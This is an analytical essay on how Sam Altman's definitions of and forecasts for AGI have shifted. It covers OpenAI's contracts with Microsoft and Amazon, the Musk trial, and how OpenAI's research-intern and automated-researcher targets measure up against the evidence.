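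These two motives would push Altman in opposite directions. Declaring AGI to get out of a contract requires a definition that is easy to meet and a term that people take seriously, but a company trying to avoid regulators' attention would rather not use the term. The newsletter The Enlightened Spectator describes a broader charge, that OpenAI keeps the definition vague so that it can claim AGI is near when it needs money and call the term sloppy when somebody wants to hold it to account. That would explain both kinds of remark, but it would also explain almost any other, which makes it hard to disprove. The newsletter does not choose between this view and the more charitable one that OpenAI's definitions changed as its understanding improved.

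The dates support only part of the critics' case. Altman was already talking about a median human in 2022, before ChatGPT came out and about two years before Heath's article. The required level of ability therefore fell below the charter's early on, but it did not fall steadily after that. The phrase "generally smarter than humans" raised it in February 2023, "Three Observations" lowered it in 2025, and the emphasis on invention in 2026 raised it in at least one respect.

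Altman's expectations of what AGI would do for the world shrank more clearly. Futurism recalled that he had once described AGI as "magic intelligence in the sky", which is hard to reconcile with his description of it as an average colleague. In 2023 he tied the changes he promised to AGI, but by December 2024 he expected most of the change to come after it. He had already written about superhuman machine intelligence in 2015, and in May 2023 he and his co-founders treated superintelligence as a separate and later stage, so he did not invent the concept to take over the promise he had made for AGI.

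Altman's defenders can say that AGI never had a fixed meaning. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss popularised it in the early 2000s. Voss defined it as AI that can reliably do any cognitive task a competent human can, and Goertzel also required a reasonable degree of self-understanding. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who preferred the term "human-level AI", proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. This is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter, but doing a job acceptably is easier than doing it better than humans. According to jasmi.news, definitions across the field have shifted towards what is measurable and achievable,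 so Altman was moving in the same direction as many others.

Another part of the defence is that people demand more as machines improve. Computer scientists call this the AI effect, which Larry Tesler summed up by saying that AI is whatever "has not been done yet". In the interview with Murati, Altman said that many people would have accepted GPT-4 as AGI ten years earlier but now thought of it as "a nice little chatbot". He thought it was "great that the goalposts keep getting moved", because it made OpenAI work harder. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has similarly argued, on a podcast from the investment firm a16z, that most people have quietly adapted to AI abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years ago.

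The AI effect is real, but it explains why the public raises the bar for AGI, whereas critics accuse Altman of lowering it. It helps his case only by suggesting that part of the lowering is an illusion. If everyone else has come to expect more of AGI since 2022 and Altman still means the equivalent of a median co-worker, he will seem to have lowered the bar even though he hasn't moved it.

The vagueness of the term "AGI" excuses Altman less than it excuses most researchers, because OpenAI put a definition in its charter and built its mission around it. He therefore had a fixed standard to cite whenever an interviewer asked. He could have said that the charter's test was a poor one and proposed a replacement, but he gave each new description without withdrawing the previous ones, which left him free to choose among them later.

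His use of discovery is the clearest example, though he moved the bar in the opposite direction from the one his critics describe. He treated discovery as a mark of superintelligence in 2023 and 2025, then called invention AGI-like in August 2026, when he had a model that he expected to invent things. He may simply have been impressed by Astra. But a definition that emphasises whatever the next model does well will make that model look close to AGI, whether the bar has gone up or down. After the release of GPT-5, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told CNBC that companies launching new models should have to disclose their results on "globally agreed metrics". Such a rule would take the choice of test away from Altman, but it would first require global agreement on the metrics.

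## Contracts and investments that depended on AGI

From 2019 until April 2026, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft gave AGI legal consequences. Under the "AGI clause", Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Some critics think the clause explains why Altman talks about AGI the way he does.

### How the clause worked

When OpenAI announced its partnership with Microsoft in July 2019, it planned to pay for computing power by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI if OpenAI built it. It is less clear what else Microsoft would have lost. The term "pre-AGI" suggests that it would have kept the older models, but Willison describes Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology as becoming "null and void". He also quotes a 2023 joke by the finance columnist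 Matt Levine, in which OpenAI's board pays the investors their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to working for humanity.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI. According to Fortune (2025), observers saw this power as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

The contract did define AGI, using the charter's definition in the singular. It became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, an entry in a live blog of the trial, gives its length as 36 pages. When OpenAI announced the partnership, it also described an AGI as able to master a field "to the world-expert level" and to master more fields than any one human. A system could conceivably do most paid work without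 meeting that standard of expertise.

In December 2024 The Information reported that a later, undisclosed agreement from 2023 had added a financial condition. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This probably did not reduce the definition of AGI to $100 billion in profit, a possibility Willison raises, because The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profits as an addition to a test much like the charter's. Under that test, a very profitable chatbot that could not do most valuable work would still not have counted as AGI.

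The profit condition made an early declaration much harder. In the wording Willison quotes, the systems only had to be capable of generating the profits, so OpenAI might have met the condition before earning the money. But it was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Even if all of the roughly $40 billion a year it was taking in by August 2026 had been profit, it would have needed two and a half years to make $100 billion.

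### The expert panel and the end of the trigger

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI gave up its sole right to declare AGI in the deal that secured Microsoft's support for its restructuring. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. The panel could reject a premature claim but could not act unless OpenAI declared AGI. The companies did not announce who the experts would be or who would choose them.

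In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging whether it had been achieved had not changed. They did not publish the definition, so it is unclear whether it still included the profit condition. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced new terms in identical wording.

| Term | Agreement of October 2025 | Agreement of April 2026 |
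|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of those rights | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | On revenue until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

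Neither company said outright that the AGI clause was gone. Willison inferred it from the statement that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses Microsoft for its customers, drew the same conclusion. In September Brockman confirmed, in remarks Siegler quotes, that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

The October terms would have applied to an internal system like the one Altman described to TIME. They counted "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research, so Microsoft would have had rights to such a system until OpenAI declared it AGI and the panel agreed. The April announcement covers only models and products, so Microsoft's rights to an internal system are uncertain.

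The April agreement also weakly suggests that OpenAI was not sure it could convince the panel it had AGI by the end of 2026. Under the October terms, verified AGI would have ended both Microsoft's exclusivity and OpenAI's payments, which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts at 20 per cent of revenue. That would be about $8 billion a year at OpenAI's August 2026 revenue rate. OpenAI could have waited eight months and escaped both if the panel had verified AGI by then, but it agreed to make capped payments through 2030.

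This suggests that OpenAI was not counting on verified AGI within the year. But it also had reason to settle quickly because it had just agreed to offer its technology through Amazon, and Microsoft had "made some noises" about disputing that deal, according to Directions on Microsoft. The contractual test may also have been much harder to meet than the one Altman had in mind when he spoke to TIME, especially if it still included the profit condition.

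Microsoft and OpenAI took AGI seriously enough to define it in 2019, and by 2025 they cared who would judge whether it had arrived. Their contracts are weaker evidence of when they expected it to arrive. The years 2030 and 2032 are limits on payments and licences, and neither company presented them as forecasts of AGI.

### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

On 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. Two days earlier The Information had reported that the rest might depend on OpenAI listing its shares or achieving AGI, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon's $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI*. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, Amazon had to pay the remaining $35 billion once OpenAI listed in the United States or met "specified milestones", whichever came first. The public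 version of the agreement omits the milestones.

Altman told CNBC that day, "We’re not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took him to mean that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause, but he ruled out only deals that end when AGI is reached. A deal that released $35 billion at that point would be consistent with his statement. In the same interview he called AGI a "near-term thing", according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

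Amazon had paid the full amount by the beginning of August, although OpenAI had not gone public. *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Amazon sent $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after that, but did not disclose which milestones had released the money. OpenAI may not have met any, because Amazon could also buy the shares whenever it liked. If OpenAI did meet a milestone, it was probably not AGI as Altman understood the term, since he told TIME later that month that OpenAI was not quite there. The report that AGI was a condition is therefore still unconfirmed.

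### Altman's testimony in the Musk trial

Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable mission to enrich themselves. Altman testified in Oakland, California, on 12 May 2026, fifteen weeks before TIME published his forecast. Two detailed accounts of his testimony, one by The Mendocino Voice (2026) and the other by Luciano-Adams (2026), *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, include no date for AGI. Such a date would have been valuable evidence because he was under oath.

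In both accounts, the parts about AGI concern control and motives. Altman recalled that in 2017 Musk had wanted majority ownership and control of a proposed for-profit arm. Altman said he did not think one person should control AGI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, then questioned Altman's motives, producing a message from that period in which Brockman and Ilya Sutskever asked Altman whether AGI was his primary motivation and how it related to his political goals. Altman explained that he had been thinking of running for governor of California.

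The lawyers had little reason to ask Altman about timing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, because the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The Information observed in *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* that the subject was ever-present but had "eluded direct discussion". The jury sided with OpenAI within two hours, after the company's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

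### Whether money explains what Altman said

If declaring AGI could free OpenAI from its obligations to Microsoft, Altman had a financial reason to say that AGI was close. If that reason shaped his claims, he would have made the boldest ones while OpenAI alone could declare AGI, then become more cautious as the later agreements reduced the reward.

| Period | What declaring AGI could gain OpenAI | Remarks that suited that interest | Remarks that went against it |
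|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to October 2025 | An end to Microsoft's rights, subject from 2023 to the reported profit condition | OpenAI knows how to build AGI (January 2025) | OpenAI has not built AGI (January 2025); AGI is "not a super useful term" (August 2025) |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | An end to exclusivity and the revenue share, if the panel agreed | "We built AGIs" (December 2025); "we basically have built AGI" (February 2026) | The February claim was "spiritual", not literal (February 2026) |
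| Since April 2026 | Nothing from Microsoft, but perhaps a higher share price at a listing | An internal AGI by the end of the year (August 2026) | "Not quite yet" (August 2026); AGI is "irrelevant" (about September 2026) |

Altman mostly did the opposite. When the clause was strongest, he denied that OpenAI had AGI and admitted that GPT-5 fell short of it. He did not say that OpenAI had more or less built AGI until a panel would have had to agree before the company gained anything from Microsoft. He gave his shortest deadline for AGI four months after the trigger was removed.

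The clause alone cannot explain what Altman said about AGI in 2025, because OpenAI had reasons both to worry Microsoft and to reassure it. OpenAI could have benefited from the clause without declaring AGI, as long as Microsoft feared that it might, and Altman's claim to know how to build AGI would have encouraged that fear. But OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval for its restructuring, and could have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not converted by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*. That gave Altman a reason to reassure Microsoft by playing AGI down.

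The clause may even have made Altman more careful. When OpenAI could trigger it alone, a casual remark from him that the company had built AGI might have alarmed Microsoft. Once a panel had the final decision, such remarks carried less risk. Around then, Altman and Jakub Pachocki also set a goal of having an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, which did not depend on the term AGI. The Decoder reported that they would "define what that means" when the time came instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

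Satya Nadella's remarks matched his company's interests more closely than Altman's did. In February 2025, when Microsoft stood to lose from a declaration of AGI, he dismissed such milestones as "senseless benchmark hacking", in The Daily Star's wording. He proposed 10 per cent growth in the world economy as a far more demanding measure of success.

Altman also has a reason to sound hopeful to investors in general, whatever his contracts provide, because people who expect AGI soon will presumably pay more for OpenAI's shares. The company announced $110 billion of new funding in February 2026, and by August it was planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. This probably affects how he talks, but it does not explain why he chose the end of 2026. If OpenAI lists in 2027 and the forecast has failed, he will have to explain why just before asking the public to buy shares. A forecast of AGI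 by 2028 would have avoided that risk. The end of 2026 would have suited an earlier plan better, reported in February, to list in the last quarter of that year.

A sales motive also doesn't easily explain why Altman dismissed AGI as irrelevant about a week after the TIME article. OpenAI's models improved greatly over these years, which would have made an honest forecaster bolder too. If Altman sincerely believed in August that AGI was months away, he would probably have told TIME much the same thing even if there had been no shares to sell.

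## Predictions and targets that have fallen due

Several forecasts by Altman and OpenAI have come due or will at the end of 2026. Altman was right that AI would start to produce new knowledge, and broadly right about legal and medical questions, but he expected agents to change companies sooner than they did. OpenAI says it met its September 2026 target of building an AI research intern, a system that does the work of a junior AI researcher. One verdict in the table comes from AGIRecord, an online archive of AI predictions.

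| Claim | Due | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that can think will read legal documents and give medical advice (Altman, March 2021) | March 2026 | True as worded, but people still supervise professional use | AGIRecord, which calls it incorrect |
| The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and change what companies produce (Altman, January 2025) | End of 2025 | Early; even at OpenAI, heavy use began in 2026 | Nobody formally, but OpenAI published data on its own staff |
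| Systems with novel insights will likely arrive (Altman, June 2025) | End of 2026 | True | Proof-checking software, for many of the results |
| AI will make very small discoveries (OpenAI, November 2025) | End of 2026 | True, and too cautious | Proof-checking software, for many of the results |
| An AI research intern (OpenAI, October 2025) | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's measurements | OpenAI |

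### Forecasts about work and science

AGIRecord rejects the 2021 prediction because no AI system reliably does this legal and medical work "at professional standard without human oversight". Altman set no such standard and wrote only that programs would do these things. By March 2026, anyone could show ChatGPT a contract or describe a rash to it and get a usable answer. EDRM's *Sam Altman's 2024 Year End Essay* (2025) mentions a course, already being prepared in January 2025, to teach legal professionals how to instruct generative AI. AGIRecord also faults the prediction because AI does not do assembly-line work or serve as a general companion, but Altman allowed ten years for those, until March 2031.

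The archive's stricter test is still reasonable, because many readers in 2021 would have pictured a program that could replace a lawyer or a doctor. By that standard, Altman was wrong. But the verdict depends on how good the advice had to be and whether a professional would have to check it, and he specified neither.

His forecast about agents is easier to check, because OpenAI has published figures on its own researchers, who had early access to the models and strong reason to use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, reports that at the start of the year the company's median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using coding agents "only in modest amounts". Until June, the research organisation's agents together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Willison (2026) remarked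 that the use of coding agents took off at OpenAI in 2026, as it did for almost everyone else.

Altman missed only narrowly. In January 2026 Willison wrote that models from November 2025 had tipped across "an invisible capability line", suddenly making much harder programming problems solvable. Agents that could change what a company produces seem to have arrived near the end of the year Altman named, and the change itself followed some months later. Altman had also written only that this change "may" happen.

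The forecasts about science did better. In January 2026 Kevin Weil, who runs OpenAI's work with scientists, wrote "We’re still early" in OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026). *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late September OpenAI's Tejal Patwardhan had told developers that its models had helped solve more than 100 mathematical problems that had been open for decades. OpenAI's models also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which Altman discussed in an October interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in October because of a sign error, but the many remaining results are more than enough to count as novel insights.

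OpenAI's November 2025 forecast was too cautious. OpenAI expected very small discoveries in 2026 and larger ones in 2028 or later, but the Navier–Stokes result was not very small. At least in mathematics, the larger discoveries came about two years early. Altman and OpenAI therefore do not always err on the side of optimism, although the company could see its next models taking shape when they made their two forecasts about discoveries in 2026.

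### The research intern

On 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI announced its revised agreement with Microsoft, Altman was asked on a livestream when AGI would happen. He said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that AGI would be a process "over a number of years", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He gave a goal instead of a date for AGI: "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the roadmap, which included an AI intern in September 2026 as an intermediate step. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, the intern would speed up the work of human researchers, while the 2028 system would run research projects on its own.

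Each target included a month and a job, so both are easier to check than most of Altman's statements about AGI, though neither included a criterion for success. By March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had described the intern more fully, as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days. OpenAI used almost the same description when it declared success six months later, so it did not invent the definition at the last minute to fit the result. The September report defines the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled person several days.

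Pachocki was the first to suggest that OpenAI had met the target. He told TIME in August that Astra could do experimental work that had taken a human researcher a week. A week is longer than the definition requires, but he described one kind of task and gave no success rate. On 6 September OpenAI wrote that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". Altman announced it on 29 September at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, saying "We now have an AI research intern." Constantin reported that Patwardhan, who spoke after him, said the models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help.

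Patwardhan's figure of a third would be low for an employee, but it counts only work finished without any help, and OpenAI's definition allows a person to direct the intern. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) compares this to managing a human intern.

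OpenAI's case is weaker on task length. The definition includes work that takes a few days, but the longest tasks discussed in the September report take four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) summarised new figures that OpenAI published on 18 November.

| Time a human would need | Success without intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
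|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Patwardhan's "day-long" tasks were probably the ones in the lower row. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so their unaided success rate on work lasting several days is presumably even lower. OpenAI has good evidence that its agents often do a day's research work alone. Pachocki's example is the main evidence for work lasting several days.

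The percentages also apply only to tasks that researchers chose to hand over. OpenAI acknowledged that the mix of tasks had changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. If they stopped giving agents hopeless tasks, the success rate would go up even if the model stayed the same.

OpenAI's figures on activity are easier to misread. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the 3.1 agent-workdays as more than three days of research output for each day a human works. But OpenAI had measured how long its agents ran, and an agent can run all night without producing anything useful. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with these metrics.

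No outsider seems to have checked the claim before Altman announced it. Gear Live complained that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks its agents had completed, and left out uncertain cases. The figures may still be accurate, and OpenAI probably would not have published how often its agents needed help if it only wanted to impress people. But outsiders cannot see how hard the tasks were or how readily the classifier counted them as complete.

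An outside evaluator can draw the conclusion instead of the company, as the nonprofit METR did with Anthropic in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI cautions that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's estimate also concerns the speed of progress, which would not settle whether a system deserves to be called an intern.

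OpenAI probably met the target by its own definition, mainly because that definition is easy to meet. A system qualifies if it can sometimes do well-defined tasks with a person directing it.

### AGI in 2026, an automated researcher in 2028

OpenAI has described the 2028 target in stronger and weaker terms. In October 2025, it was a fully autonomous researcher. In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) listed an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals, ahead of speeding up the economy and giving everyone a personal AGI. But Altman and Pachocki wrote only that by March 2028 AI systems, working with people, may be doing "a significant fraction of our research". They added that entirely automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. The September report again promised an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but one that works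 under human supervision.

OpenAI could meet one of these versions in 2028 and miss another. By the autumn of 2026, its agents were finishing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them, so AI systems may already be doing a significant fraction of the research. OpenAI is much further from a system that can run its own projects. Kahn describes something between the two, a 2028 system that could choose what to investigate and would need less help from people in running the experiments.

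The date is odd whichever version one takes. Altman expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, fifteen months before the deadline for the automated researcher. But one might expect a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do to be able to do AI research, which is the intellectual work OpenAI knows best.

OpenAI set the 2028 date ten months before Altman spoke to TIME. The company repeated it on 6 September, eleven days after the interview appeared, and reported "strong progress" towards it, which suggests the date was still current. A target of "by March 2028" does allow for success in 2027, and OpenAI may privately expect to be early.

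Both dates could also be right if AI research is one of the last jobs that machines learn, because the charter's test covers only "most" valuable work. AI would first master office work and ordinary programming, then well-defined research tasks, and only later choosing research questions and managing a project over many months. AGI would arrive sometime before that last step. This order is even less surprising if Altman still thinks of AGI as a median co-worker, because the median person cannot do AI research either.

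In his remarks to TIME, Altman put more weight on invention, which seems closer to research. By that standard, the two dates are consistent only if a system can solve problems posed by others before it can decide which problems are worth solving. There is good evidence for this order. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's models were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades, yet its agents failed at almost two-thirds of day-long research tasks when working without help. A mathematical problem has an exact statement, and a computer can check the proof. A researcher trying to improve a language model has to guess which of fifty ideas to test with scarce computing power, and may not know for weeks whether the guess was good.

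OpenAI's staff describe the same gap between solving problems and choosing them. In the September report, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of agents' output. The researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last, according to The Rundown AI. The gap may therefore close before 2028.

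If AGI arrives in December 2026, before the automated researcher, the system Altman calls AGI will be unable to replace the people who built it, which is a modest idea of AGI. With a more capable system, OpenAI could put thousands of copies to work on AI research in January 2027. So either Altman means the modest kind, or OpenAI expects to beat its March 2028 target for an automated researcher by more than a year.

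### What Altman told David Senra

On 23 August 2026, three days before TIME published its article, the podcaster David Senra released an interview in which Altman said, "I think I was wrong about a few things." He named the economy's inertia, with people who "keep doing the same things", and concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time* quotes the passage at length.

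Altman was talking about business, though out of context the remark sounds like a retreat from his AGI forecasts. Senra had repeated a prediction by Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, that 2026 would be the year when every business was up for grabs, and Altman disagreed a little. He said that when GPT-4 came out in 2023 he had expected much more disruption very soon, with "the software business up for grabs right away", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. According to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), a long Chinese translation of the interview, he added that AI is one of the most incredible technologies ever invented but that society will adapt to it more slowly.

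The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* points out that Altman did not say which of OpenAI's forecasts he now considers wrong, or how far away the changes are. If he expected rapid disruption in 2023, he had stopped saying so by January 2024, when he told an audience in Davos that AGI would change jobs much less than people thought. His admission best fits the forecast about agents joining the workforce in 2025.

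The admission also does not contradict the year-end statement. OpenAI could have AGI internally in December even if other companies went on working as before. Altman remained confident about capability in the same interview, saying that the smartest people were about as smart as the smartest models and that this was about to flip.

His distinction has held up fairly well so far. The forecasts about discoveries concerned capability, and they came true. The forecasts that proved too early, about software companies in 2023 and agents in 2025, depended on firms changing how they work. Chatbots have spread fast, and *Sam Altman on AI Transformation* reports that around 49 per cent of American adults use them. But people can use a chatbot without changing how they do their jobs.

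Altman's forecast for 2025 was probably wrong partly about capability as well, since an agent has to be reliable before a company can depend on it. Inertia is a convenient explanation because it puts the fault with customers, but it does not explain why the median researcher at OpenAI, which makes the agents, was using them only modestly at the start of 2026. Once the models improved, the researchers' use rose so quickly that by August agents were running for three times as many hours as people worked. This looks much more like the result of better agents than of a change in stubborn habits.

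Altman gave Senra some evidence for each explanation. He admitted that he still copies and pastes between messaging apps and hunts through his inbox for the least painful email, although he has Codex and thinks it would be faster, which points to habit. But he also called the lack of an "iPhone moment" for AI "mostly a product failure", and in 虎嗅网's translation he complained that the models do not have enough context about him and his work. If they lack the context to answer his email well, he has some reason not to use them for it.

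## What OpenAI has said and built since the interview

Within two weeks after TIME published Altman's forecast on 26 August 2026, OpenAI released Astra, the company's president said he believed it had reached AGI, and an unreleased OpenAI system solved a famous math problem. Altman does not appear to have said that the internal system he forecast now exists.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Around 1 September, Altman complained on a podcast that AGI was badly defined and called it an "irrelevant marketing term". Hermes, a machine-written blog post that draws on a Guardian report, quotes him without naming the podcast. It is a weak source, but the remark is consistent with what he told CNBC a year earlier, that AGI was "not a super useful term".

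If Altman meant the year-end statement, he was predicting when he would apply a marketing term, and being right would tell people little about the system itself. Or he may have been avoiding an awkward question, since OpenAI was about to launch Astra and he had just told TIME that the company was not quite at AGI.

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days. According to Axios, this was OpenAI's largest training run yet, using more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas, and the first in which other models had a significant role in supervising the training. Greg Brockman called the model a "generational leap". He told reporters he thought that when people look back for the arrival of AGI, "it might be about this model", and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

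Reports differ on how firmly Greg Brockman claimed that AGI has arrived. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Washington Post story in which he left the decision to the reader but added, "I think we're there." Siegler quotes Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack, who heard Brockman call AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and say it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

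Someone then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Without confirming that it was, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Altman had used similar language in February, when he withdrew his claim to have basically built AGI by calling it a spiritual statement.

The press did not agree on what Brockman thought Astra had achieved. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, measured the claim against the charter's definition. Constantin's article defined AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, the looser phrase Altman used in 2023. Brockman may have had neither definition in mind. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry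 thing" and said OpenAI had once imagined a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

Franzen wrote that OpenAI itself says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, but Axios reported this as Brockman's personal belief, and the quotations support Axios. The difference matters because eWeek had worded the year-end forecast as a system "the company would call AGI". By that wording, OpenAI came close to fulfilling the forecast in September, though it did not formally declare AGI. The better-supported wording is a system that Altman would call AGI, in which case Brockman's opinion doesn't count. Altman had said "not quite yet" when Astra was already good enough to show to customers. Unless Astra improved a great deal in the last weeks before its release, he and Brockman judged much the same model differently.

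Siegler thought Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term and was disappointed by how flippant he sounded. He pointed out that OpenAI itself had done a lot to give the word so much meaning, and that reporters were bound to put the closing line in their headlines.

### Altman in September

On 2 September, at a G20 meeting of innovation ministers in North Carolina, Altman told Axios to take his word for it that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". He also said models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". His remarks, a week after the TIME article, suggest that successors to Astra were well under way, though a model that is "coming soon" may be finished, half trained or only planned.

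Altman expected OpenAI to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". The Next Web interpreted this as a promise to release models more slowly than their abilities would allow. Slower releases would not affect the year-end forecast, which is about an internal system. But on 11 September, Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, in an interview that OpenAI should neither train nor deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, Fortune, 2026). A rule about training can also delay an internal system.

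Altman seemed ready to accept such a delay. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, reported that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development, and that he alluded to a pact with other laboratories to slow down while safety work caught up. He called a share listing "ill-timed" and said it would not happen before 2027. OpenAI could therefore miss Altman's deadline for reasons unrelated to what its researchers can build. A safety pause would also give him a respectable explanation for missing it, and outsiders would struggle to check whether that was the real reason.

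Altman made his most extravagant remark about Astra in a second Axios interview, published on 7 September. He said that anyone who wants a company now has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". Taken literally, this describes something far beyond the median co-worker he once used to define AGI, yet less than two weeks earlier TIME had reported him as saying that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI. He was encouraging people to start businesses, and probably meant that Astra gives expert advice on any subject, not that a founder can leave it to work alone for a month.

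Altman's most useful comment on definitions since the TIME article is in the Fortune interview. Shontell asked whether he agreed with a working definition of AGI as AI that outperforms humans at "most economically viable work". He said yes, but added that many people define it very differently. He warned that there could be "too much focus on the pedantic: Are we there? Are we not there?"

If Altman also had that definition in mind when he spoke to TIME, his forecast was bold, because the definition is nearly the same as the charter's. But he was giving a one-word agreement to someone else's phrasing, which had "viable" where the charter has "valuable". He then dismissed the question of what exactly counts as AGI as pedantry. He may sincerely believe that the exact line is unimportant, but then a date for AGI was an odd way to describe OpenAI's progress, since it predicts when that line will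 be crossed.

### Whether the internal system exists

Neither Altman nor OpenAI appears to have announced between October and early December that the year-end system exists or is late. In a Cheeky Pint interview published on 29 October, Altman and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, discussed security flaws, swarms of agents and the price of computing. The published list of topics includes mathematics but not AGI. On the podcast released on 6 December, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", which does not sound like an announcement that AGI has arrived.

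OpenAI has strong models that it has not released. Fortune distinguishes Astra from the "unreleased system" that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI has credited later mathematical results to internal models. These may be several systems or successive versions of one. In his answers to Fortune three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Altman gave no sign that he would call any of them AGI.

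His forecast could therefore come true without any new technical development. For example, Altman could decide on 30 December that a model OpenAI had been using since September counts as AGI.

### New knowledge

When Altman previewed Astra to important customers, he called inventing new things that matter "a very AGI-like thing". By that test, OpenAI's systems have done very well since August, at least in mathematics.

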